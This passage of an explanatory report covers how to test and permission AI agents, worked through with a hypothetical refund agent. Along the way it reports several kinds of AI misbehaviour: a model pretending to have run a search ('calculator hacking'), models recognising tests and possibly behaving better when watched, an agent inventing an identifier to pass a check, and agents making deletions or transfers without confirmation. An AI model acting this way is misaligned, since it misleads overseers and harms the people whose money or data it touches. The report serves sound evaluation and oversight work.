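| Closer to the real GPT-5.4 rate, small changes | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 (unchanged rates) |

The first two rows combine three releases and cover only disallowed content, because the hard prompts don't test for the other categories. Of the six large changes that the hard prompts failed to predict, three concerned extremist content. Every model had a failure rate of zero on the hard prompts about extremist content, so those prompts couldn't predict a change in either direction.

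Across all 20 categories, replay was not significantly better than assuming rates would stay the same (p = 0.66). GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as its predecessor in many categories, so assuming no change was a good guess. Replay helps most when a new version behaves very differently, but the shop doesn't know beforehand whether it will.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If an error occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate had been 11.0, so a forecast of no change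 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own live conversations with GPT-5.4, so any difference from the live rates could only come from the replay software. The software accounted for most of the largest errors, and without its effect the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The shop can run the same test before relying on a replay. If the current version gets 3% of refunds wrong in live use but only 1% in a replay of the same tickets, the replay is faulty.

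The researchers finished the forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out, using software they had improved since the release, but froze them before anyone on the team had looked at the live results. The audit would also have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, but the researchers ran the audit afterwards, when they already knew about the problem. OpenAI tested its own method, and outsiders can't repeat the tests without the private conversations.

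Replaying traffic is unlikely to catch rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The shop has far fewer tickets. If it replayed 1,000 of them without an error, the result would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, by the rule of three.

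### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It may lead the model to behave better in the test than in live use, which would make the test score too high.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own runs and label each one as real use or a test. A separate monitor checked the model's reasoning for metagaming, their term for reasoning about how someone is overseeing or scoring the model.

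| Source of the transcripts | Labelled as a test | Contains metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Traditional tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0.8% to 76% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. Most of its mistakes on real traffic involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

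A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about it while working. On the programming and mathematics tests, the detector recognised nearly every run as a test, but the model never mentioned in its reasoning that somebody might be testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). It mentioned this in 26.8% of runs on tests designed to reveal scheming. The risk is therefore probably greatest when the shop tests whether its agent breaks rules, for example by inventing a customer identifier to get past a check.

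Replaying real tickets removes clues that the agent is being tested, such as a customer called "Test User" with an order for exactly $100. But simulated tools can introduce new clues, and the figures in the table come from chat.

### Replaying an agent that uses tools

A chat model only has to write its next reply, but an agent also needs results from its tools. If the shop connected the candidate to the live tools, it would pay real refunds during the test. Recreating the agent's original environment exactly is often impractical.

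Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model play the tools. They took about 120,000 recorded coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had a new model, GPT-5.5, redo the last part of each one. GPT-5.4 answered its tool calls, using four sources:

- the recorded session, so that an identical call could get an identical result
- the program code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where the simulator could run commands
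- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

They tested realism by giving a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the start of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asking it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these sources and 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when it had all four.

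This tests whether the results look real, not whether they are correct. If a simulated lookup gave the lamp's price as $45, the judge might well accept it, but the correct refund of $42 would then look like a mistake. The researchers had also tuned the simulator over eight rounds against a judge built on the same model, so a different judge might notice more. A second comparison provides better evidence. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved at about the same rates as in real use.

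Replay becomes less reliable once the candidate takes a different path. Suppose that in the recorded run on the lamp ticket, the old agent looked up the order, asked the customer whether she wanted a refund, and paid it when she said yes. The candidate also looks up the order, so the recorded result still applies. But then it asks for a photo. The customer's recorded reply, "Yes, please", doesn't answer that request, and nobody knows what she would have sent. If the candidate offers a replacement instead, it needs the stock level from that day. Each further step depends less on the record and more on the simulator. A forecast would help most when the candidate is very different from the old agent, but that is also when the candidate is most likely to leave the recorded path.

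The shop can avoid some of this guesswork because it owns the order database. It can restore the records from the time of each ticket and run its real look-up code on them, sending payments to a mock ledger. DoorDash similarly turns each support transcript into a test scenario. A mock server supplies data that fits the delivery, and a language model plays the customer, based on the story and behaviour in the transcript.

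The old agent's decisions can be wrong, so someone still has to grade the results. Staff can save time by starting with the tickets on which the two versions disagree. If the versions disagree on 30 of 1,000 tickets, reading those 30 at three minutes each takes an hour and a half. But if both versions refund the lamp that the cat broke, that ticket won't be among the disagreements, so staff should also read a random sample of the tickets on which the versions agree.

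Replay can be quick once the software exists. DoorDash built a system that tests its shopping assistant by reconstructing sessions and grading them with a model. A full regression test used to take more than six hours by hand and now takes about 20 minutes.

### Shadow runs

Recorded tickets go out of date, so Williams and colleagues suggest replaying the most recent traffic. They found that the rate of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week for a single model than it did from one model to the next, though changes to the model's instructions during those weeks may explain part of this.

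In a shadow run, the candidate works on current tickets alongside the live agent, and software records the candidate's actions without executing them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* suggests shadow runs for high-risk uses in medicine because they test the system under real conditions without risk to patients. *Offline Eval to Shadow Test to Canary Rollout*, a guide from the release software vendor FeatBit, advises letting an agent plan its tool calls but blocking their execution. The block has to cover every tool that changes something, including those that send emails and close tickets.

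Reading live records can also spoil the comparison. If the live agent refunds the lamp before the candidate reads the order, the candidate sees the $42 refund and correctly declines to issue another. The log then shows a disagreement, although both versions were right. The shop can prevent this by saving a copy of the order when the ticket arrives and giving the candidate that copy.

A shadow run can reveal problems that old tickets don't contain, such as questions about a new product or a look-up that times out at busy hours. It roughly doubles the cost of running the agent, and it can't show how customers would respond to the candidate, because they only see the live agent's replies. First-hand accounts of shadow runs with agents seem rare, so the case for doing shadow runs rests more on this reasoning than on published results.

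### Canary releases

In a canary release, the candidate's actions take effect, but only on a small share of the work. Suppose the shop's agent has grown to 10,000 actions a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong. The shop gives 500 of those actions a day to a new version, which gets 1% wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none, the shop needs

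*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995 / 19) / 0.005² ≈ 3,190

canary actions. This is the earlier formula for comparing two versions on separate tickets. The 19 is there because the old version handles 19 times as many actions, so its error rate is known much more precisely.

At 500 actions a day, the test takes six to seven days, and about 32 wrong actions take effect in that time. The old version would have made about 16 on the same work, so the test adds about 16. If each is a $40 refund, the extra errors cost about $640.

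| Canary's share of the work | Days to detect the fault | Wrong actions by then | Further wrong actions if grades arrive a week late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31 | 31 | 7 |
| 5% | 6.4 | 32 | 35 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 35 | 140 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 47 | 350 |

Giving the canary a smaller share of traffic hardly reduces the number of wrong actions before the shop has enough data, because revealing the fault takes about the same number of actions at any share. A smaller share does reduce the damage done while the shop waits for grades. If the grades arrive at once, a 20% canary causes almost no more harm than a 1% canary and gathers enough data a month sooner.

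A small share also limits the damage from severe faults. If the new version got 5% of its actions wrong, the shop would need about 185 canary actions to detect the problem. That would take about nine hours and let through about nine mistakes, compared with about 185 mistakes in nine hours of a full release.

These figures assume the shop can grade every action. Grading the canary's 3,190 actions alone would take staff about 160 hours at three minutes each. If the shop relied instead on complaints that revealed half the mistakes, the canary would need about 6,400 actions and would make about 64 mistakes.

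The shop should assign customers to the two versions at random. If it gave the canary only simple tickets, the new version would look better than it is. Each ticket should also stay with the version that started it, since an update can arrive mid-task. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a team that solved this by running the old and new versions side by side and gradually moving traffic to the new one.

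The shop should also write down its stopping rules before it starts. For example, it could withdraw the new version immediately if a payment exceeds $100 or goes to the wrong customer, and otherwise wait until it has enough graded actions to compare error rates.

### Is production the only true test?

Some engineers think AI systems need to be tested on live traffic. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026), which is mainly about the systems that serve models to agents, treats live traffic as the benchmark because no recording fully matches it. *Testing AI Where It Actually Runs* (2025), a practitioner's blog post, calls it reckless to ship AI without testing it in production.

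The experiences of Shopify and Lyft support this view, since live use revealed problems that their tests had missed. Anthropic had a similar experience with Claude Code, its coding agent, in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of user complaints to three changes:

| Change | Why testing didn't stop it | Days until Anthropic reversed or fixed it |
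|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | Tests showed slightly lower intelligence, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed | 34 |
| Deletion of old reasoning when a user returned after an hour | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, but only in sessions that had been idle | 15 |
| An instruction to keep answers short | The tests Anthropic ran showed no decline, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop | 4 |

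The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own daily use of the product. An unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

But the same case shows that production can be a poor test. Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. The three changes also affected different users at different times, which made the decline look broad and inconsistent. Customers had weeks of worse results before Anthropic could explain them. The company now plans to run broader tests and wait longer before releasing changes that could make the agent less capable, and to release them more gradually.

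A live test is also riskier when nobody has to approve the agent's output before it takes effect. Shopify's canary was fairly safe because a merchant had to switch on each workflow before it did anything. The refund agent pays at once, so its customers and the shop bear the cost of every mistake. The shop should therefore use replay to remove the faults it can anticipate before using production to find the rest. A version that gets 5% of refunds wrong would probably make about 50 mistakes in a replay of 1,000 old tickets, without moving any money.

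### Grading a sample of live work

After the full release, the shop can grade only a sample of the agent's work. *Evaluating AI Agents in Production*, a guide for developers, recommends running a strong model grader on a small sample of live transcripts and cheaper classifiers on a larger one. Grading happens after the agent has replied, so it doesn't delay customers. The guide also cites a survey by LangChain, a maker of agent software, in which 52.4% of respondents tested their agents offline and only 37.3% evaluated them on live work.

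A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate but contains few errors. If 0.5% of actions are wrong, 200 random transcripts will contain one wrong action on average. The shop can find more by oversampling suspicious actions, such as refunds that a classifier has flagged, but it then has to correct for the oversampling when it estimates the error rate.

Suppose the classifier flags 500 of a day's 10,000 actions. Staff grade 100 of the flagged actions and find 6 wrong, then grade 400 of the other 9,500 and find 1 wrong. The estimated number of wrong actions that day is

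500 × 6/100 + 9,500 × 1/400 ≈ 54,

or about 0.5%. Simply dividing the 7 errors by the 500 graded actions would give 1.4%, nearly three times too high. The estimate is still rough. One error in 400 is consistent with anything from almost none to about 130 wrong actions among those the classifier didn't flag.

The graders need regular checks too. According to Dropbox's *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale*, the company's engineers labelled a sample of outputs by hand every few weeks and compared the labels with the model grader's scores. When the labels and scores diverged, the engineers changed the grader's instructions or its model.

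### Connecting late results to actions

Complaints, returned goods and chargebacks can arrive weeks after a refund. The shop can learn from them only if it knows which action caused them. It should give every action an identifier and store it with the ticket, the order, the payment reference, and the versions of the model, instructions and tools. When a bank reports a chargeback, software looks up the payment reference and attaches the chargeback to the original action. Without a record of these versions, the shop might blame the current version for a mistake that an earlier one made.

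The log should also include tickets on which the agent did nothing. If a customer was owed $42 but got no refund, there is no payment reference, so her complaint has to be traced through the ticket.

Late results make new versions look better than they are. Suppose 1% of each version's refunds eventually lead to a complaint, and half of those complaints arrive within a week. After the new version's first week, its refunds will have a complaint rate of at most 0.5%, while the old version's refunds from two months ago will have the full 1%. The new version will seem at least twice as good, although the two are equal. The shop should compare refunds of the same age, for example by counting only complaints that arrive within seven days of each refund.

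Even then, complaints are a biased sample. Anthropic notes that user feedback is sparse, leans towards severe problems, and rarely explains what went wrong. The shop can use complaints to find faults, but it should estimate its error rate from the graded random sample.

### Detecting drift

Drift is a change over time in the agent's work or results, often without any change to the agent itself. The supplier's thinner boxes are an example. Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 random tickets a week, and normally 10% of them concern partial damage. By chance alone, that share will vary with a standard deviation of about one percentage point:

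√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000) ≈ 0.95%.

If the shop sets an alarm at three standard deviations above normal, the alarm goes off when the share passes about 13%. With the thinner boxes, it rises to 18%. In the earlier tests, the agent got 21% of partial-damage tickets wrong and 1% of the others, so its expected overall error rate rises from 3% to

0.18 × 21% + 0.82 × 1% ≈ 4.6%.

The shop learns this without grading any new refunds. It can set similar alarms on the average refund, the number of tool calls per ticket, and the share of tickets that go to staff. These alarms can't show whether a change is harmful, since a busy holiday season could also set them off. The shop should therefore do some extra grading whenever one goes off.

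To find the cause, the shop can check its nightly test suite. If live results get worse but the suite's score stays the same, the tickets have probably changed. If both get worse, the cause is more likely the model or a tool. *Testing AI Where It Actually Runs* also recommends permanently keeping a small share of traffic on an old version known to be good. Like the fixed baseline for test scores, this makes a slow decline visible. If quality falls on the rest of the traffic but not on the old version, the shop's own changes caused the drop.

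This old version provides a comparison rather than the ground truth the blog post claims, because both versions can be wrong about the same refund. It also needs updating whenever the shop changes its refund policy, or it will start making new mistakes.

### Turning failures into test cases

Once the shop understands a failure, it can make sure that the next version faces the same situation. *Evaluating AI Agents in Production* recommends keeping four things from every diagnosed failure. For the $84 refund, they would be:

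- the transcript of the original run
- a specific label, such as "refunded an undamaged item"
- a test case with the ticket, the records at the time, and the correct refund of $42
- a grader that fails any other refund

Nobody could work out what to test from a vague label such as "reasoning problem". The test should also run the current agent on the ticket, because regrading the old transcript would only confirm the old mistake.

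Adding every failure would fill the suite with near-copies. If 40 customers received refunds for undamaged items, the shop should group those failures, choose one representative case, and keep links to the others. If the same kind of mistake returns after a fix, the chosen case was too narrow. The guide then recommends broadening it instead of adding another 15 examples. The shop might vary the product, the number of items, and how the customer describes the damage.

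Grouping failures also helps a team decide what to fix first. When Shopify sorted its model's failures, 25% involved emails and 16% involved unusual combinations of conditions. The company added training examples of both, and of edits to existing workflows, and closed the gap with the old agent in two weeks.

Shopify now retrains its model every week on live conversations in which the merchant switched on the workflow and a model grader gave a high score. If a shop copied this method and its grader wrongly approved refunds for undamaged items, the next version would learn to make them, and the same grader would approve those too. Complaints wouldn't reveal the error, so the shop would need people to grade a random sample of the training examples before each retraining.

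## Deciding which actions may run unattended

The shop now has to turn its test results, replays and graded samples into permissions. One permission for the whole agent would be too broad, because good performance on one kind of action is weak evidence of good performance on another. Suppose the shop now gets 2,000 refund requests and 20 account deletion requests a day. It tests the agent on 1,000 of these requests, chosen at random, and the agent handles them all correctly. By the rule of three, the agent's error rate on refunds is probably below 0.3%. But only about 10 of the 1,000 were deletion requests, and ten correct deletions are consistent with an error rate of up to 26%.

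The shop should therefore give permission by action type and define each type narrowly. "Refunds of up to $100 on the customer's own order" is narrow enough for software to recognise, while "payments" is too broad. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives an example from CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent. After a developer approves a command that fetches a page of documentation, a later command may begin the same way but then write to a file, so CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

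### Sorting the actions

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that reversibility matters most, because a mistake that can be undone does limited damage. The paper is about AI models that build, defend and test software, but the point applies equally to refunds. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reversibility depends on the tool and on how practical a rollback is, not on who authorised the action. A deleted account, for example, is just as hard to restore if a manager approved the deletion.

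The shop should also consider the cost of an error, the number of actions a day, and how long a mistake would go unnoticed, because the total loss grows in proportion to each. If the agent issued 2,000 refunds a day and a fault made 5% of them wrong, at $60 each, the shop would lose $6,000 if somebody noticed after a day and $180,000 if nobody noticed for a month.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also asks whether an adversary can influence the action's inputs. In the shop, customers write the tickets, and some want refunds they aren't owed. Finding no errors on ordinary tickets doesn't show that the error rate will be low on tickets from someone who keeps trying new wording until it works. The shop should test such tickets as a separate group.

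Dayos, an automation company described in IMDA's framework, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review them. Its agent handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets and access requests, without an engineer, though the employee who made the request confirms the result. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos counts everything in the 60% as reversible, which seems generous for access requests, because withdrawing mistaken access doesn't undo what somebody read in the meantime.

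For the shop, the result could look like this:

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Cost of an error | Volume | When somebody would notice | Evidence needed to run unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a ticket to another queue | Yes | Low | High | Within hours | Schema and rule checks |
| Reply to a customer | No | Usually low | High | Within days, if she complains | Schema and rule checks, a pre-action check for promises of money, a bound on the error rate |
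| Refund up to $100 | Partly | $60 | High | Perhaps never, if it is too large | Schema and rule checks, a pre-action check, a bound on the error rate, a shadow run |
| Delete a customer's account | No | $20,000 | Low | When the customer next logs in | The same as for refunds, with a much lower bound; until then, a person approves each one |
| Delete a database and its backups | No | No clear limit | Almost none | Within minutes | None is enough, so the agent gets no tool for it |

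IMDA is stricter in one place, where it lists payments and messages among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval. That would cover every refund and reply. Elsewhere, it describes having people approve only payments above a set amount, as the shop does with its $100 limit.

### The expected loss

Suppose the agent has now passed 1,000 independent trials of each action, with all run-time checks on. A wrong refund costs $60, which is the average payment of $40 plus $20 of staff time. A wrongly deleted account costs $20,000, because the shop's business customers keep their order histories and price agreements in their accounts, and some would leave if they lost them.

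| | Refunds | Account deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a day | 2,000 | 20 |
| Upper bound on the error rate | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Wrong actions a day at that bound | 6 | 0.06 |
| Cost of each | $60 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss a day at that bound | $360 | $1,200 |

The same test result supports very different losses. To bring deletions down to $360 a day, the shop would need an error rate of at most

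360 / (20 × 20,000) = 0.09%,

which takes about 3/0.0009, or 3,300, clean trials. The agent also has to be much better than 0.09% to have a good chance of passing them all. If its real error rate were 0.03%, it would still fail at least one of the 3,300 trials 63% of the time.

Making deletion reversible may be easier. The shop could hide a closed account for 30 days, tell the customer, and erase the data only after that. Suppose restoring a hidden account costs $500, and customers notice four out of five mistakes in time. The average cost of a wrong deletion would then fall to $4,400, and the expected loss at the original 0.3% would fall to $264 a day, without further trials.

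Two risks with the same expected loss are not always equally easy to survive. If mistaken refunds and mistaken deletions each lose an average of $360 a day, the refunds cause six small losses daily, while the deletions cause one $20,000 loss about every eight weeks. A small shop might survive the refunds but be ruined by a single deletion.

One fault can also cause errors in hundreds of refunds on the same day. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) recommends a fixed ceiling on what an agent may do in one action without approval, however confident the agent is, but warns that many actions below the ceiling can add up. With a limit of $100 each, 2,000 refunds could cost the shop $200,000 in a day, compared with a normal total of about $80,000. A daily cap of $100,000 would halve the worst case.

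### Counting the checks only once

The 0.3% bound already includes the benefit of the run-time checks, because they were on during the trials. It describes the errors that might still get through. If a developer knows that the pre-action check catches 90% of wrong refunds and reduces the bound to 0.03%, they count the check twice, and the expected loss appears to be $36 a day instead of $360.

The reduction could be valid if the trials had run with the check off, but the shop would then need to know what share of this agent's errors the check catches, and it can't measure that from a run with no errors. Testing the whole system with the checks on is simpler. The resulting bound holds only while the checks run with the same settings, so the refunds have to stop if a check fails or somebody switches it off.

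If staff corrected some of the agent's proposals during the trials, the results measure how the agent and staff performed together, so they don't support letting the agent work alone.

### When approval is cheaper than evidence

At the 0.3% bound, an unattended deletion has an expected loss of $60. A three-minute review costs $1.50, and if the reviewer catches 90% of errors, the remaining expected loss is $6, for a total of $7.50. An unattended refund has an expected loss of 18 cents, so a $1.50 review would cost more than it could save.

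*CASEL* (2026) turns this comparison into a rule for choosing how to handle each action. The options are to run it directly, verify it, try it in a sandbox, ask the user to clarify, ask for approval, or abstain. The rule picks the option *m* with the lowest value of

*p*(*m*)*c* + *λk*(*m*) + *μq*(*m*),

where *p*(*m*) is the chance of an error under that option, *c* is the harm an error would do, *k* is the computing cost, *q* is the cost of interrupting people, and *λ* and *μ* are weights. *CASEL* estimates the chance of an error for each action while the agent is working. A fixed permission for each action type is cruder, but it is easier to test and to explain to an outsider.

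Reviewing 20 deletions a day takes an hour. Writing the 2,300 extra test cases, at ten minutes each, would take about 380 hours, roughly as long as a year of reviews. The shop may reasonably decide to keep having a person review deletions.

The reviews can also supply the missing evidence. At 20 a day, the shop would see 3,300 deletions in about five and a half months. If reviewers checked each one and approved them all unchanged, the result would support the 0.09% bound. IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers reject or change an action, since a low rate may mean they approve everything. An excellent agent would also produce a low rate, so the shop can occasionally test reviewers by showing them a deletion it knows is wrong, with the tool disconnected, to see whether they reject it.

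### Enforcing the permission in software

Telling the agent to ask before doing anything drastic isn't enough. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether agents know when not to act. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash carried out a mass deletion without asking for confirmation and deleted the archive folder it had just created. In another, all three models shown sent an implausible bank transfer without pausing, and GPT-OSS 120B entered the recipient as "IRS Tax Department". These are selected failures, so they don't show how often agents act this way.

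The shop's software should therefore decide which actions run. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that applies its rules in a fixed order. It blocks forbidden actions first, then allows the types on an approved list, and sends everything else, including actions nobody anticipated, to a person for approval. The approved list also reduces the number of requests reviewers see, because people who see too many start approving them by reflex.

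The agent mustn't be able to approve its own actions. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined 26 systems in which language models trade options. Seventeen didn't require a human step on each order, and 13 could reach an unlimited loss, which is possible because the seller of certain options owes more the further a price rises. The brokerage tastytrade requires a token from a dry run before an order, but the agent that requests the token can also use it. Two brokers' products required the customer to approve every order but could still reach an unlimited loss, because nothing capped the loss on an approved order.

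### Setting the threshold before the results

Someone who answers for the losses should set the threshold, not the developers who want to release the agent. Under IMDA's framework, an organisation's leaders define permitted uses and limits, and product teams do the testing. In the shop, the developers would supply the error rate and the owner would decide what loss is acceptable. The owner's estimates can leave out harm to other people, such as the trouble a customer has when her order history disappears, so the head of customer service should agree to the estimates too.

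Suppose that before the tests, the owner limits the expected loss from each action type to $400 a day. Refunds pass at $360, and deletions fail at $1,200. If the agent had failed one of the 1,000 refund trials, the upper bound on its error rate would have been about 0.47% and the expected loss about $570, so refunds would have failed too. Without a limit set in advance, someone would probably have argued that $570 is very little compared with $80,000 in daily refunds. The shop should also set the cost of each error and the rules for running and scoring the trials before testing begins.

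### Withdrawing a permission

A permission should come with the conditions that end it:

- One serious error suspends the permission immediately, just as it would end a canary release.
- So does a graded sample with too many errors. If the real error rate is 0.3%, a random sample of 1,000 refunds will contain eight or more errors only about 1% of the time, so the shop could use eight as its limit.
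- A change to the agent suspends the permission for the new version until it has passed the tests.
- If a check or the approval system stops working, the affected actions stop too. IMDA likewise recommends denying actions by default when nobody is available to approve them.

IMDA also lists changes in the business or in regulations as reasons for a new review. It suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refinements to the instructions. The shop should be careful about which changes it treats as minor, since the request for short answers that made Claude Code worse would probably have counted as minor.

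Withdrawing an agent's permission to act unattended is practical only if something else can take over its work. Reviewing all 2,000 refunds would take 100 hours a day, so a shop without a dozen spare reviewers would be tempted to leave a faulty agent running. The shop should decide which refunds can wait and keep an earlier version of the agent ready, to be used if it doesn't have the same fault.

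### Records that an outsider can check

An auditor should be able to recalculate the 0.3% and the $360 without asking the developers. For each permission, the shop should keep:

- the exact action type, with its limits per action and per day
- the versions of the model, instructions, tools and checks
- the test cases, how the shop chose them, and every trial, including failures and discarded runs
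- the graders' instructions and calibration results
- the cost estimates and the threshold, with the date on which the shop fixed them
- the name of the person who gave the permission, and the risk that person accepted
- later errors, suspensions and changes

The date shows whether the threshold was set before the results came in, but only if nobody can change the date afterwards. IMDA recommends logs that don't let anyone delete failures. One of its case studies describes how Terminal 3, a data privacy company, limits an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside the credential, and a tamper-proof ledger records every step, including blocked actions. The case study doesn't include an independent test.

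The record also has to cover what the tests left out. Huo and colleagues recommend reporting both the pass rate and how many kinds of failure and situation the tests covered. An outsider could then see, for example, that the 1,000 refund trials included no gift orders.

### Does this burden stop useful agents?

A small organization may not be able to write 1,000 test cases for every action, and an agent that must wait for approval before each one saves little work. Safeguards can also stop an agent from finishing its tasks, as in the customer-service study that Dantas and colleagues reviewed. How much safeguards reduce usefulness in general is still unclear. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for seven of their survey's nine main claims as very low certainty.

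The burden is smaller if the shop widens the agent's permissions in steps. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 daily refunds are for $20 or less, and a wrong one costs $35 including staff time. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1% and the expected loss is at most $140 a day, well under the $400 limit. The agent can start on those refunds while staff handle the rest. If staff then grade a random 50 of the agent's refunds each day and find no errors, the shop will have 1,000 clean cases after two weeks. Before letting the agent handle refunds up to $50, the shop needs new trials on refunds between $20 and $50, because larger claims may involve different problems.

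*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system at an early step of this kind. Its agents can read data and edit files in the user's own workflow directories without approval, but they need approval every time they submit a workflow. Before letting an agent resubmit a repaired workflow by itself, the developers want evidence that it can do so reliably without human correction. They plan to use recorded failures and user feedback as evidence.

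Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, took similar steps with coding assistants, according to IMDA. It first gave them only to its own employees, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools, and is now extending them to other agencies. It also lets users run some commands in a sandbox without asking for approval each time, which makes the assistants easier to use.

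Some actions will never justify the work of gathering enough evidence to let them run unattended. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats autonomy as a privilege with three budgets: money, risk and human attention. An hour a day spent on deletions fits the shop's attention budget, so the shop loses little by having a person approve them. The objection is stronger for a task with many expensive, irreversible actions that need decisions within seconds. Nobody can approve those in time, so if the evidence isn't good enough, the operator has to do without the agent.

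### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act will make part of this procedure compulsory for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Providers must test such a system before it goes on the market or into service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. They must also reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable", for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The article doesn't set an acceptable error rate or specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

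These duties don't apply yet. The law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed key obligations. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
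| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The Annex III uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that only refunds damaged lamps probably isn't covered, but one that decides which customers may buy on credit might be. Providers of high-risk systems will also need a plan for monitoring them after release. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that the Commission must publish guidance and a template for that plan by 2 September 2027.

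Singapore already has a framework specifically for AI agents, but following it is voluntary. The government launched it on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The current version, 1.5, dates from 20 May and was updated on 5 June. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

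The framework recommends testing whether an agent completes whole tasks, follows policy, uses its tools correctly and copes with errors. It also advises organisations to repeat these tests on varied data, release the agent gradually, and decide whether they can tolerate the remaining risk. Article 9 calls for thresholds set in advance, but the framework's advice on testing before release does not. A shop could follow that advice and still choose its $400 limit after seeing the results.
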